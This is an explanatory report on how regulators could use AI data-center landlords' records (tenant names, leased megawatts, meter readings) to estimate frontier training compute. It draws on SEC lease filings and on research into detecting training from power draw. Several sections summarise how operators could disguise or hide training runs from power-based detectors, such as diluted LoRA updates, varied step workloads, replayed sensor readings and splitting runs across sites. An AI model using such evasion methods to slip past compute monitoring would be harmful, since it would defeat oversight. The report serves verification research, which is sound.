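# Reporting the Tenants and Utilization of AI Data Centers to Regulators

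## What a data-center operator can see of its tenants' computing

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and the power supply, cooling and network lines they need. Companies train and run large AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips at once, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and a site with that many chips can draw as much electricity as a city. Model developers often own neither the chips nor the building. They rent computers from a cloud company, which may in turn rent the hall where the computers stand.

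Governments first took an interest in data centers because of their electricity use, and more recently because of what runs inside them. A regulator that wants to know who is training the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, can ask the developers, but then has to rely on what they say. It can also ask data-center operators, because large data centers are hard to hide, few companies run them, and the operators know who pays them rent.

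The regulator might ask a data-center operator for the names of its major tenants, the capacity allocated to each (the power or floor space that the contract reserves), and the utilization (the share of capacity in use). The operator can take the names from its files, and it can report allocated capacity once the term is defined. Utilization is much harder to report because the operator can measure the electricity going into a hall but very little of what the machines do with it.

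### Kinds of facility

The phrase "data center operator" covers companies that do different jobs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which requires larger sites to report their energy use, sorts data centers by who runs the computers. An enterprise data center serves only the company that operates it. In a colocation data center, one or more customers install and manage their own servers, storage and networks. In a co-hosting data center, the operator supplies the building and computers as a service, and customers run their own applications on those computers. Article 2, which contains these definitions, does not define cloud data centers separately, but a cloud company with its own machines in its own building fits the co-hosting definition.

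The Commission describes a colocation operator as one that "manages and sells space, security, network access, power and cooling capacity". That list does not include servers, and most of the limits on what an operator can report follow from that.

The industry divides colocation into retail and wholesale. Retail operators rent out single racks or fenced-off cages, often to hundreds of customers. Wholesale providers lease whole halls or buildings, usually to a few large tenants on long contracts. The Commission's definition covers both, since a single customer is enough. When one tenant takes a whole building, the building's power meter effectively measures that tenant's use, but a retail operator has to read separate circuits to measure one customer's. Computing on the scale of frontier training falls in the wholesale category.

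Industry analysts use "hyperscale" only for data centers with at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet of floor space and more than 100 megawatts (MW) of power, according to *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for US lawmakers. A hundred megawatts would supply about 80,000 American homes. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and they both own and lease data centers. A regulator who knows that a site is hyperscale therefore still doesn't know whom to ask about the machines in it.

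### From landlord to AI developer: Denton, Texas

A site in Denton, Texas, is an example of how the roles are divided. Core Scientific, a company that grew by mining bitcoin, owns and operates the buildings. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud (a company that rents out AI chips), puts its machines there. *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CoreWeave would use the site to provide computing to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists the cost of converting the bitcoin buildings as $635 million.

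The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centers using satellite images and company disclosures. Epoch's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) puts the Denton site's IT power, which covers computing equipment but not cooling, at 262 MW. Epoch estimates that the chips there are equivalent to about 253,000 Nvidia H100s, an older AI chip used as a common unit of computing power.

In 2025, the GPU cloud company CoreWeave offered roughly $9 billion for its landlord, Core Scientific, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October, according to The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact*. Had they accepted, one company would now hold both the building's records and the machines' records.

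Core Scientific knows that CoreWeave is its customer, how much power it has promised to deliver, and how much CoreWeave takes. It has to know the size of the power bill to pass it on. For the fourth quarter of 2025, it split its colocation revenue into $25.0 million of license fees and $6.3 million of "power fees passed through to customer".

"Allocated capacity" needs a definition. In March 2026 Core Scientific reported that it was on track to deliver about 590 MW to CoreWeave across its sites by early 2027 and had energized about 350 MW. On the same day, it was billing for nearly 200 MW, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). An operator asked only for its "capacity" could have honestly given any of these figures, and the largest is about three times the smallest. The European Commission also distinguishes the installed IT power demand (the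 sum of the nominal demand of the equipment actually in the rooms) from the rated load (the most that the building's power and cooling can support). A landlord knows the rated load from its own engineering, but the installed demand depends on what equipment the tenant has put in.

CoreWeave can see computing activity that its landlords cannot. At the end of 2025 it ran 43 data centers in space leased or licensed from others, and CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* warns investors that the company does not control how those facilities operate. It does control the computers, and its monitoring software, Mission Control, tracks GPUs, network and storage in real time. A dashboard described in CoreWeave's *Slurm Job Metrics* follows individual jobs run through Slurm, a widely used program for scheduling work on large clusters. The dashboard shows a timeline of each job's state and alerts about failing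 hardware. Another product page, CoreWeave's *More visibility, fewer issues*, advertises live figures for the traffic between each server and the outside internet.

If OpenAI is the user, only it can tell whether a month of work at Denton was one training run, a hundred small experiments or answering users, and add that work to whatever it ran at other companies' sites. CoreWeave tells investors that customers can move capacity freely between training and inference (running a finished model), so the purpose of the building doesn't show which of the two a customer is doing.

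The "if" is needed because outsiders have to infer who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the "likely" user at Denton. For a smaller Georgia site where CoreWeave also owns the chips, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) lists OpenAI as a "speculative" user. The chip count is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimated that Denton had 67 MW and 65,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 29,000 of the newer B200 chips that it believes CoreWeave uses there. Two weeks after that date, The Information, citing internal company communications, reported that more than 16,000 GPUs were online, a figure repeated in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). Many chips may have been installed but not yet running, or the estimate may have been too high. CoreWeave could settle the question from its inventory, but Core Scientific probably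 could not.

The chain can also be longer. CoreWeave's customers include several hyperscalers. A hyperscaler could rent chips from CoreWeave and sell a developer access to them, which would put three contracts between the landlord and the developer.

If the European definitions applied to Denton, Core Scientific would be the colocation operator and CoreWeave the colocation customer. The developer, OpenAI, would fit no category, because a co-hosting customer must be in a data center where one operator supplies both the building and the servers.

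The table shows who would normally hold each record in a chain like this one. Contracts can change who holds a record, for instance when a landlord's technicians also install servers for the tenant.

| Record | Landlord | GPU cloud | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Lease with the GPU cloud: power, space, term, price | The lease, and the contract with the developer | Contract with the GPU cloud |
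| Power meter | Draw of each hall or circuit | Draw of each server, often each chip | Whatever readings the cloud shares |
| Access log | People who enter the building | Its own staff's visits; remote log-ins to its systems | Log-ins by its own staff |
| Network connection | Lines into the building and between rooms | Traffic of each server | Traffic of its own jobs, and its content |
| Chip inventory | Racks and deliveries, at best | Every chip, by model and condition | The chips assigned to it |
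| Job record | None | Start, end, servers and hardware load, if it runs the scheduler | Complete, with the purpose of each job |
| Model | None | Normally none, since code and data are confidential | Complete |

A landlord that has fitted out a hall for a tenant can make a fair guess at the generation of the tenant's chips from the cooling and power it was asked to provide. CoreWeave, for example, asks its landlords for liquid cooling and extra power, which sometimes require extensive retrofits. A landlord learns less from the network. It may sell network access, but CoreWeave has built its own fiber backbone between data centers, and a landlord has no need to measure traffic on a tenant's own lines.

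### Four meanings of utilization

People in the industry use "utilization" for at least four different ratios:

- **Space leased:** the share of the building's capacity under contract, which property companies call occupancy.
- **Power drawn:** the electricity the equipment takes, as a share of the power reserved for it.
- **Chips busy:** the share of time in which a chip has some program running on it.
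- **Peak arithmetic achieved:** the operations (single arithmetic steps) that the chips carry out, as a share of the most they could in theory perform.

A hypothetical hall has 10 MW of IT power, all leased to one tenant, so the landlord's books show it as 100% full. The tenant installs 5,000 chips. Each draws 1.4 kW when working and 0.6 kW when idle, including its share of the surrounding server and network. Over a month the chips work 75% of the time, so their average draw is 5,000 × (0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 6,000 kW, or 6 MW, which is 60% of the hall's IT power. While working, the chips reach 40% of their theoretical peak, so over the month they do 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of the arithmetic they could do.

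Next month the tenant stops training and uses the same chips to answer users' questions. Now every chip is busy all the time, but it spends most of that time waiting for data from memory, so it draws 1.2 kilowatts and reaches 10% of its peak. The landlord's meter again reads 6 MW. The amount of arithmetic has fallen by two thirds, and nothing in the landlord's records has changed. (The meter could not have reached 10 MW in either month. With all 5,000 chips at full stretch the hall would draw 7 MW, because this tenant has leased more power than its chips need.)

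Real utilization figures can differ widely depending on the definition, even for the same machine in the same hour. The Congressional Research Service cites a test in which eight advanced GPUs trained a large model for eight hours and were on average 93% utilized, a measure of how busy the chips were. Researchers who estimate the size of training runs commonly assume a figure closer to a third, by which they mean the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that is achieved.

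The GPU cloud can measure all of this, though its figure for peak arithmetic also rests on an assumption. CoreWeave's job dashboard compares performance with a fixed peak for each chip model, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100 and 4,500 trillion for a B200. It uses the H100 figure when the software does not recognize the chip. The achieved rate also varies within a job, and CoreWeave tells customers to expect dips when a job loads data or saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model. These dips do not show up in an annual average or on a meter that covers a whole hall.

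Billing is also a poor guide to use, because a data-center operator and its tenants can all bill in full for a hall that is half idle. CoreWeave's large customers sign multi-year take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave is itself a tenant, and it warns investors that it could end up leasing more data-center capacity than its customers use and pay for.

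### Compute providers as record keepers and verifiers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using data from cloud providers. Heim and colleagues observe that governments mostly rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that the companies have growing reasons to slant those reports. Frontier training needs so much computing that only a few providers can host it, and those providers already keep detailed records to bill customers and repair machines. Heim and colleagues conclude that a government could use the providers as intermediaries, much as it uses banks against money laundering. Their proposals for record keeping and verification are the ones that bear on reporting, though they also propose that providers secure the models and cut off customers who break the rules.

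In record keeping, as the paper uses the term, the provider passively stores what it already collects about customers and their usage, and hands it over when a law or a warrant requires. This helps a regulator follow trends and, after an accident, trace who ran what. In verification, the provider actively checks a customer's claims. It can confirm who the customer is, which is also the idea behind proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers. It can also classify a workload as training or inference, and estimate how many operations the workload used, which the paper calls compute accounting.

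Compute accounting comes in two versions. The theoretical version needs only billing data:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak rate × time × assumed utilization

In a footnote, Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked 2023 US executive order, would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak. That chip count looks high, because at the H100's usual 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, those inputs give nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations. About 38,000 chips would be enough. Either way, the theoretical version gives a ceiling on how much computing a customer could have done with its chips. The empirical version replaces the assumption with measurements, such as readings from counters on the chips, memory traffic and the data passing between servers.

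There is strong evidence that providers can keep records. The paper draws on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small companies, and CoreWeave's later documentation supports the finding for at least one major GPU cloud. The evidence that providers can classify workloads is weaker. Classifiers trained on a public set of more than 3,000 GPU workloads told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, and other researchers have classified high-performance computing jobs from power draw alone. But Heim and colleagues point out that researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves on a handful of hardware setups, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a job, which would make it less efficient, or split it between providers. Providers cannot currently check details such as the training data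 without looking at the customer's code and files.

All of this presupposes a provider who runs the machines. Heim and colleagues write of providers that house the chips in their own facilities and operate them, and at Denton two companies share that role. If the regulator's questions went to Core Scientific, most of the paper's list would come back blank:

- **Customer identity.** The landlord can supply this for its own tenant. It has no billing address, log-in or IP address for the tenant's customers.
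- **Hardware configuration and hours of use.** These are the inputs to the theoretical estimate, and the landlord has neither. Its nearest substitutes are the megawatts reserved and the months on the lease.
- **Power draw.** The landlord has it for a hall or a circuit. The paper treats power as a weak proxy even for a single server, because consumption does not rise in step with performance, and suggests calibrating it for each device. A landlord would need to know the device first.
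- **Traffic between and within servers.** These patterns help to distinguish training from other work. They arise inside the tenant's own network, out of the landlord's reach.
- **Load on the chips, memory traffic and counters by number format.** A provider needs software access to the machines to read these.
- **Training settings, data and changes to the model's weights.** The landlord has none of this, and the GPU cloud normally has none either.

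A GPU cloud provider may also see only part of its tenants' computing. Heim and colleagues note that chip-level readings are hard to collect on "bare metal" servers, where the customer controls all the software. CoreWeave rents out such servers and still offers detailed readings, but it does so through scheduling and monitoring services that it manages. If a customer were large enough to bring its own scheduler, CoreWeave might have hardware alerts but no job record.

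Heim and colleagues worry about developers that own their data centers or have close financial ties to their cloud company, because both sides then gain from a false report. They suggest outside inspection and whistleblower protection in such cases. A wholesale landlord is better placed to report independently because it is a separate company with its own lease and its own meter. It could not say what a tenant had trained, but its figures would make it difficult for the tenant to pass off a 260 MW site as a 60 MW one.

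## What tenant and power figures would reveal about a training run

Suppose an AI developer leases 100 MW of IT power from a wholesale provider, fills the space with chips and trains a model there. The provider reports the developer's name, the leased capacity and the meter readings to a regulator. To judge whether the developer could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations, the regulator has to estimate how many chips the power could run, how many operations per second those chips could perform, and how many days the run would take.

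### From megawatts to days

The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power per chip. Solving the theoretical compute-accounting formula for time then gives the length of the training run in days.

The landlord knows only the IT power, so the regulator has to assume the power draw, peak speed and utilization of the chips. A chip like the H100 draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and network, and peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. A hundred megawatts then supports about 71,000 chips. At 40% of peak, they perform a total of 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in 41 days.

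Epoch AI's estimate for the Denton site allows the same calculation for the newer B200. The site has about 966 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 100 MW would support the equivalent of 96,600 H100s, or about 42,500 B200s. Each B200 accounts for 2.35 kW of the site's IT power, far more than the chip alone draws, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds the processors, memory and networking in the same server, plus another 14% for the other computing equipment in the building.

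A site's peak speed depends as much on the number format as on the chip. Epoch AI rates chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers because it believes most frontier training runs now use them. A B200 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the 100 MW site would have a peak of 1.9 × 10^20 operations per second, nearly twice the reporting threshold US officials proposed for computing clusters in 2024.

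| Chip and number format | Chips in 100 MW | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-like chip, 16-bit | 71,000 | 41 days | 4 days |
| B200, 16-bit | 42,500 | 30 days | 3 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 42,500 | 15 days | 1.5 days |

All three rows assume the chips reach 40% of peak. If they reached only a third of peak, the 15 days would become 18. So the same lease is consistent with a run of two to six weeks, and the landlord can't narrow the range. But on any of these assumptions, a tenant with 100 MW can complete a run of 10^26 operations within two months.

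### Adding one figure at a time

A tenant's name alone gives the regulator someone to question and a way to match leases in different places, but it doesn't narrow down the amount of computing. A large AI tenant also may not be a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

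**Allocated capacity** sets a ceiling on how much computation a tenant could do. Based on the B200 figures for 8-bit numbers, 100 MW could deliver about 2.4 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for 24 runs of 10^26. The ceiling is more useful for small tenants. A company with 4 MW would need a full year for one such run, so a regulator could exclude it from consideration if it were sure the company had no chips elsewhere.

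**Annual energy.** A constant 100-megawatt load uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. The 15-day run would use about 36 GWh, or 4% of that. A tenant that used less than 36 GWh in the year probably did not do the run there, but almost any busy tenant will have used more.

Suppose instead that the landlord reports 438 GWh, an average of 50 MW. Half the chips could have been idle, or all of them could have been running at typical power. In a briefing on Europe's reporting rules, Uptime Institute, a technical body for the data-center industry, said that IT equipment typically draws 40% to 60% of its nameplate power (the maximum on the manufacturer's label). Equipment rated at 100 MW could therefore average 50 MW with all of it switched on. A regulator who divided 50 MW by 2.35 kW would count about 21,000 chips when there might be 42,500.

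Uptime's range covers IT equipment in general, but training runs equipment harder. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how these sites affect the power system, describes training as running thousands of chips at or near rated power for days to months. The right correction therefore depends on the workload, which the regulator is trying to find out.

All this assumes an honest tenant. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared work a dishonest one could hide from a perfect meter. Their starting point is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the voltage of the chip, and the operator controls all of these. An operator can therefore run its declared work cheaply, and spend the energy that a more wasteful honest operator would have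 used on something else. The energy budget limits the hidden work, as a fraction of what the machines could do at their peak in the declared format, to

β = [h × (r_high − r_low) + s] ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work occupies, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might take, s is the slack per unit of capacity in fans, idle chips and other overhead, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can take. Hidden work must also fit into the remaining machine time, but the operator can loosen this limit by switching to a faster number format. If declared 16-bit work fills half the time, 8-bit work in the other half can add as many operations as 16-bit work running at its peak rate for the full period.

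Using measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues put β at 1.16 in the worst case. A schedule they constructed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41. Giving the verifier extra powers, such as re-running the declared work under the same conditions, lowered the bound to 0.059. If the A100 result carried over to the B200s at the 100 MW site, that would still be a lot of computation, since 5.9% of a year's peak capacity is about 3.6 × 10^26 operations. A landlord's energy report would also come with no declared workload to compare it against.

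Monthly energy figures show when the tenant's machines came on and whether they stood idle for long. They can also contradict a developer's account. If a developer said it had trained a model of 10^26 operations at the site in March, but the March reading was 7 GWh, the site could have supplied only about a fifth of the run, which would need 36 GWh (15 days at 100 MW). Because the run would last only half a month, monthly figures would not show when it started or ended if the chips went straight on to other work.

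**Hourly power.** Hourly figures give the regulator some evidence of whether a data center is running training or inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* likens training at this resolution to a large, fairly steady industrial load, whereas inference rises and falls with users' requests. A load that peaks every afternoon and sinks every night is therefore probably inference. A flat load is harder to interpret because it could also come from a mix of the two. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a common arrangement in which inference gets priority on a pool of chips and training jobs use the rest, which evens out the total. Companies want to keep the chips they have paid for busy overnight, so a flat load isn't necessarily a sign of concealment.

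### Telling training from inference by power draw

Faster measurements can do much better, and several research groups tested them in 2026. The main question for a landlord is where the sensor has to be installed.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 25 non-AI workloads and both training and inference of 17 openly available language models. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI workloads with 97% accuracy on models excluded from its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, when the chip rewrites the model's parameters at each step. Power dips during the update because the chip spends most of that time moving data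 to and from memory.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The hardest to catch trained only a small add-on to the model, a technique called LoRA, and spread the updates thinly among real inference. The original classifier caught 30% to 74% of these traces. Training it on the other three disguises raised this to 48% to 88%, and a rule written to detect the power dip raised it to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, with models of at most 21 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to other hardware.

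A cheaper method uses the sensors already on the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp summarize work by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, who read power, temperature and similar counters once a second. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time on average across twenty families of disguise, but it caught only 42.6% of the hardest, again a diluted form of LoRA. The operator's own software reads these counters, so a dishonest operator could also replay old readings. In a leased hall, the tenant has the counters, and the landlord would need the tenant's permission to put a probe inside a server.

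A meter on the building's supply is more realistic for a landlord. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on a rhythm that large training runs share. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then pause at lower power to exchange results. An inference server keeps adding and dropping requests, so its power fluctuates without a regular rhythm.

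The beat drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and even a small drift makes tests for a fixed frequency much less reliable. One such test caught 98% of runs with a perfectly steady beat, but only 59% after a small drift. Kimpson and colleagues instead cut a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, calculate which frequencies are strong in each, and look for the strongest sequence of frequencies that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. Sonar operators and physicists searching for gravitational waves use the same technique. In the training-run tests, it caught at least 96% of runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

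The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds it was no better than chance. An hourly figure averages over thousands of beats. This method therefore can't use a landlord's ordinary billing data, even if that data is detailed by the electricity industry's standards.

Of eight ways to hide a training run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step greatly reduced detection. In its strongest form, this disguise hid 73% of five-minute recordings. Because a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, Kimpson and colleagues also combined the recordings over a day. This caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took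 93% more computing.

These numbers are promising, but they come from simulated power traces. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. The detector also responds to any regular cycle, so it could be triggered by a group of servers that only processes incoming prompts or by a large batch of model evaluations. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the cycle completely, and an operator might install them to help the electricity grid. Even a correct detection shows only that some training is happening. The detector can't measure the run's size or pick out one run among several that the operator is allowed to do.

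Taps on the network links between chips could add evidence, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that using them requires trusting hardware the operator controls.

### Other workloads, other sites and other users

The 100 MW developer may be doing very little training. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) cites a projection by the electrical equipment company Schneider Electric that inference will make up 85% of AI computing load by 2028. With that split at this site, training would get 15 MW, and a run of 10^26 operations would take about 100 days instead of 15. The lease, the tenant's name and possibly the annual energy use would be the same in both cases.

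Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to tell apart. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it did. Producing the attempts is inference, even though it is done to train the model. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson and colleagues included reinforcement learning among their workloads, so their accuracy figures do not show how a classifier would label it.

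The developer's own records are a much better source on what the computing is for. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their computing between uses. A more detailed proposal in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) would have each company log every workload with its type, model, chips and GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66% of the computing at a company that is not slowing down and 20% at one that is, a difference that power readings could not reveal.

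Dean and Larsen accept that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A landlord's data could help auditors check whether the developer logged all its GPU-hours. At full use, the 100 MW site produces about 31 million GPU-hours a month. If the developer logged 10 million and the meter showed a full load, an auditor would know to ask about the rest. The landlord's data would not help if the developer logged all its hours but mislabeled them.

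A developer can also spread its computing over several sites. If it leased 25 MW from each of four landlords, a run that would take 60 days at one site could take 15 days across all four, plus any time lost to communication between them. Each landlord would truthfully report a medium-sized tenant. The regulator would have to add up the leases to see the developer's total capacity, and would still not know whether the developer was using the four sites to train one model or four.

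A single campus can have more than one landlord. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site if they share a hardware owner or operator, though they may not be networked together. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio combines tents, colocation facilities and Meta's own buildings, according to an Epoch AI note quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, which puts its power use at 691 MW. Reports from colocation operators would cover only part of Prometheus. Fast meters at every building might show the same pattern of power use in each, but none of these studies tried that.

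Subleasing causes the opposite problem. If a GPU cloud holds the 100 MW lease, a single customer using all of it would need 15 days for 10^26 operations, while each of 20 equal customers, with 5 MW, would need about 300 days. The landlord's report is identical in both cases, so the regulator would have to ask the cloud company how its capacity is divided. The regulator also could not find a developer's total capacity by adding up leases, because a developer that rents from three GPU clouds does not appear under its own name in any landlord's report.

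### Training runs are getting smaller

The calculation so far has treated 10^26 operations as the mark of a frontier model. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, undermined that assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a company clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

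The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

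A tenfold cut, to 10^25 operations, changes what landlords would have to report. The 100 MW site could perform that many in a day and a half. A developer willing to wait 90 days would need only 1.7 MW, or about 715 B200s, which fit into ten of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A retail colocation customer could rent that much. A rule that covered only tenants above, say, 20 MW would still catch the biggest companies, but it could no longer support the claim that nobody else had the power for such a run.

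backslashN called the news "really bad" for most proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another forum user, 2001zhaozhao, took the news to mean that secret projects are easier than Plan A's authors had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

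Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, was less pessimistic, arguing that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations, and that what matters is how much computing the dangerous abilities need. For example, if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut the requirement to a third, a model of the same ability would still need 10^26. These figures are an outsider's guesses. At the 100 MW site, the larger run would take 45 days and the smaller one 15, but the lease would look the same for both.

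I think both sides are partly right about landlords' data, because it still identifies the companies with the most computing but is getting worse at ruling out everyone else. Anthropic still considers computing worth measuring, and in September described it as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

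### What satellite images and permits already reveal

Outsiders already estimate the power of many large sites, which gives a regulator a starting point. Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It counts the cooling units and fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate IT power. Permits and company statements provide a check. For a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers of two fans each, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

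The method does not always work so well. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for one building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. It initially got an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooling for another. Amazon's standard design has no visible fans, so the cooling model does not work on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

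Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 100 MW site, an outside estimate within that margin would be between 71 and 140 MW, which implies that a run of 10^26 operations would take between 11 and 21 days. The landlord's exact figure would narrow this to 15 days if the regulator had guessed the chip and number format correctly. This is a small gain because the regulator is less certain about the chips and how the tenant uses them than about the building.

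Ranking sites is harder. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that Epoch AI expects the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

Confidential reports would be most useful for facts that satellite images don't show. Epoch AI states that even with a perfect analysis of a building, it sometimes does not know who uses it or what portion they use, because the deals between AI companies and hyperscalers are often secret. A landlord could supply both facts, at least for its direct tenant. Reports could also cover sites that Epoch AI's database misses. Epoch AI estimates that the database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and says that many sites below 100 MW could be missing. A satellite image would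 not reveal a tenant with 1.7 MW in a shared building, but the landlord bills that tenant every month and could report it.

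## Lease confidentiality and what listed landlords already disclose

Data-center leases commonly include a confidentiality clause, which a landlord could cite when a regulator asks for a tenant's name or power draw. But landlords listed on a US stock exchange also have to tell investors about contracts that matter to their business. Several companies that rent buildings to AI firms are small enough that a single lease matters a great deal, and they have disclosed tenants' names, capacities and sometimes whole leases in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

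### Leases on the public record

In August 2025 Applied Digital, a data-center developer, leased a building in Ellendale, North Dakota, to CoreWeave. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) includes the lease as an exhibit. CoreWeave gets six halls of about 40,000 square feet, each with 25 MW for its equipment, or 150 MW in all. It can extend the lease three times, by five years each.

Applied Digital blacked out the rent per kilowatt, the target delivery dates, the length of the first term, the backup power specifications and the entire confidentiality clause in its lease. SEC rules allow this for details that are not material to investors and that the company treats as private. The company also left out the lease's schedules but promised to give them to the SEC on request, so the agency can already see more of the lease than the public can.

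Several clauses that Applied Digital left readable affect what it could report:

- **Power.** CoreWeave's rent depends on the power reserved for it. It pays separately for the electricity the building actually consumes, so the landlord's invoices contain both allocated capacity and energy use. However, CoreWeave may take over the contract with the electric utility whenever it likes, and the landlord would then stop receiving the bill. The landlord would still maintain the equipment that distributes power to each hall, and could probably take readings there.
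- **Other companies in the halls.** CoreWeave may let its own customers install and run computers in its space without the landlord's consent. For an ordinary sublease, it would have to give the landlord the subtenant's name and address. Applied Digital could therefore truthfully report CoreWeave as its only tenant while a company it had never heard of was running machines in the building.

TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI data centers, disclosed less about its contracts. According to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), the GPU cloud Fluidstack signed two ten-year leases for more than 200 MW at the Lake Mariner site in upstate New York. TeraWulf did not attach the leases, but it disclosed that Google had guaranteed some of Fluidstack's obligations and could take over a lease if Fluidstack stopped paying or became insolvent. Two other agreements give similar rights, in some circumstances,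 to "certain providers" that TeraWulf does not name. A regulator that collected tenants' names once a year could miss a change of tenant for months.

The tenant and the landlord can each be hard to identify. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) says that in March 2026 the company agreed to changes meant to improve its tenants' credit at two other Ellendale buildings, and a special-purpose company took over a lease from CoreWeave. A report giving only the name on the lease would no longer clearly identify CoreWeave. TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* describes a site in Hale County, Texas, where the data-center company Aligned owns the land and leases it to a second company, which subleases the data center to Fluidstack. If both landlords reported their tenants, a regulator could count the same capacity twice.

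### What "required by law" permits

Applied Digital redacted the confidentiality clause, but Rackspace's *Datacenter Lease* (2011) is probably a fair guide to it. That lease covers a Texas building that Rackspace, a cloud company, rented from an affiliate of Digital Realty, one of the largest data-center landlords. Much of its wording matches the CoreWeave lease, and its confidentiality clause has the same number, 17.19.

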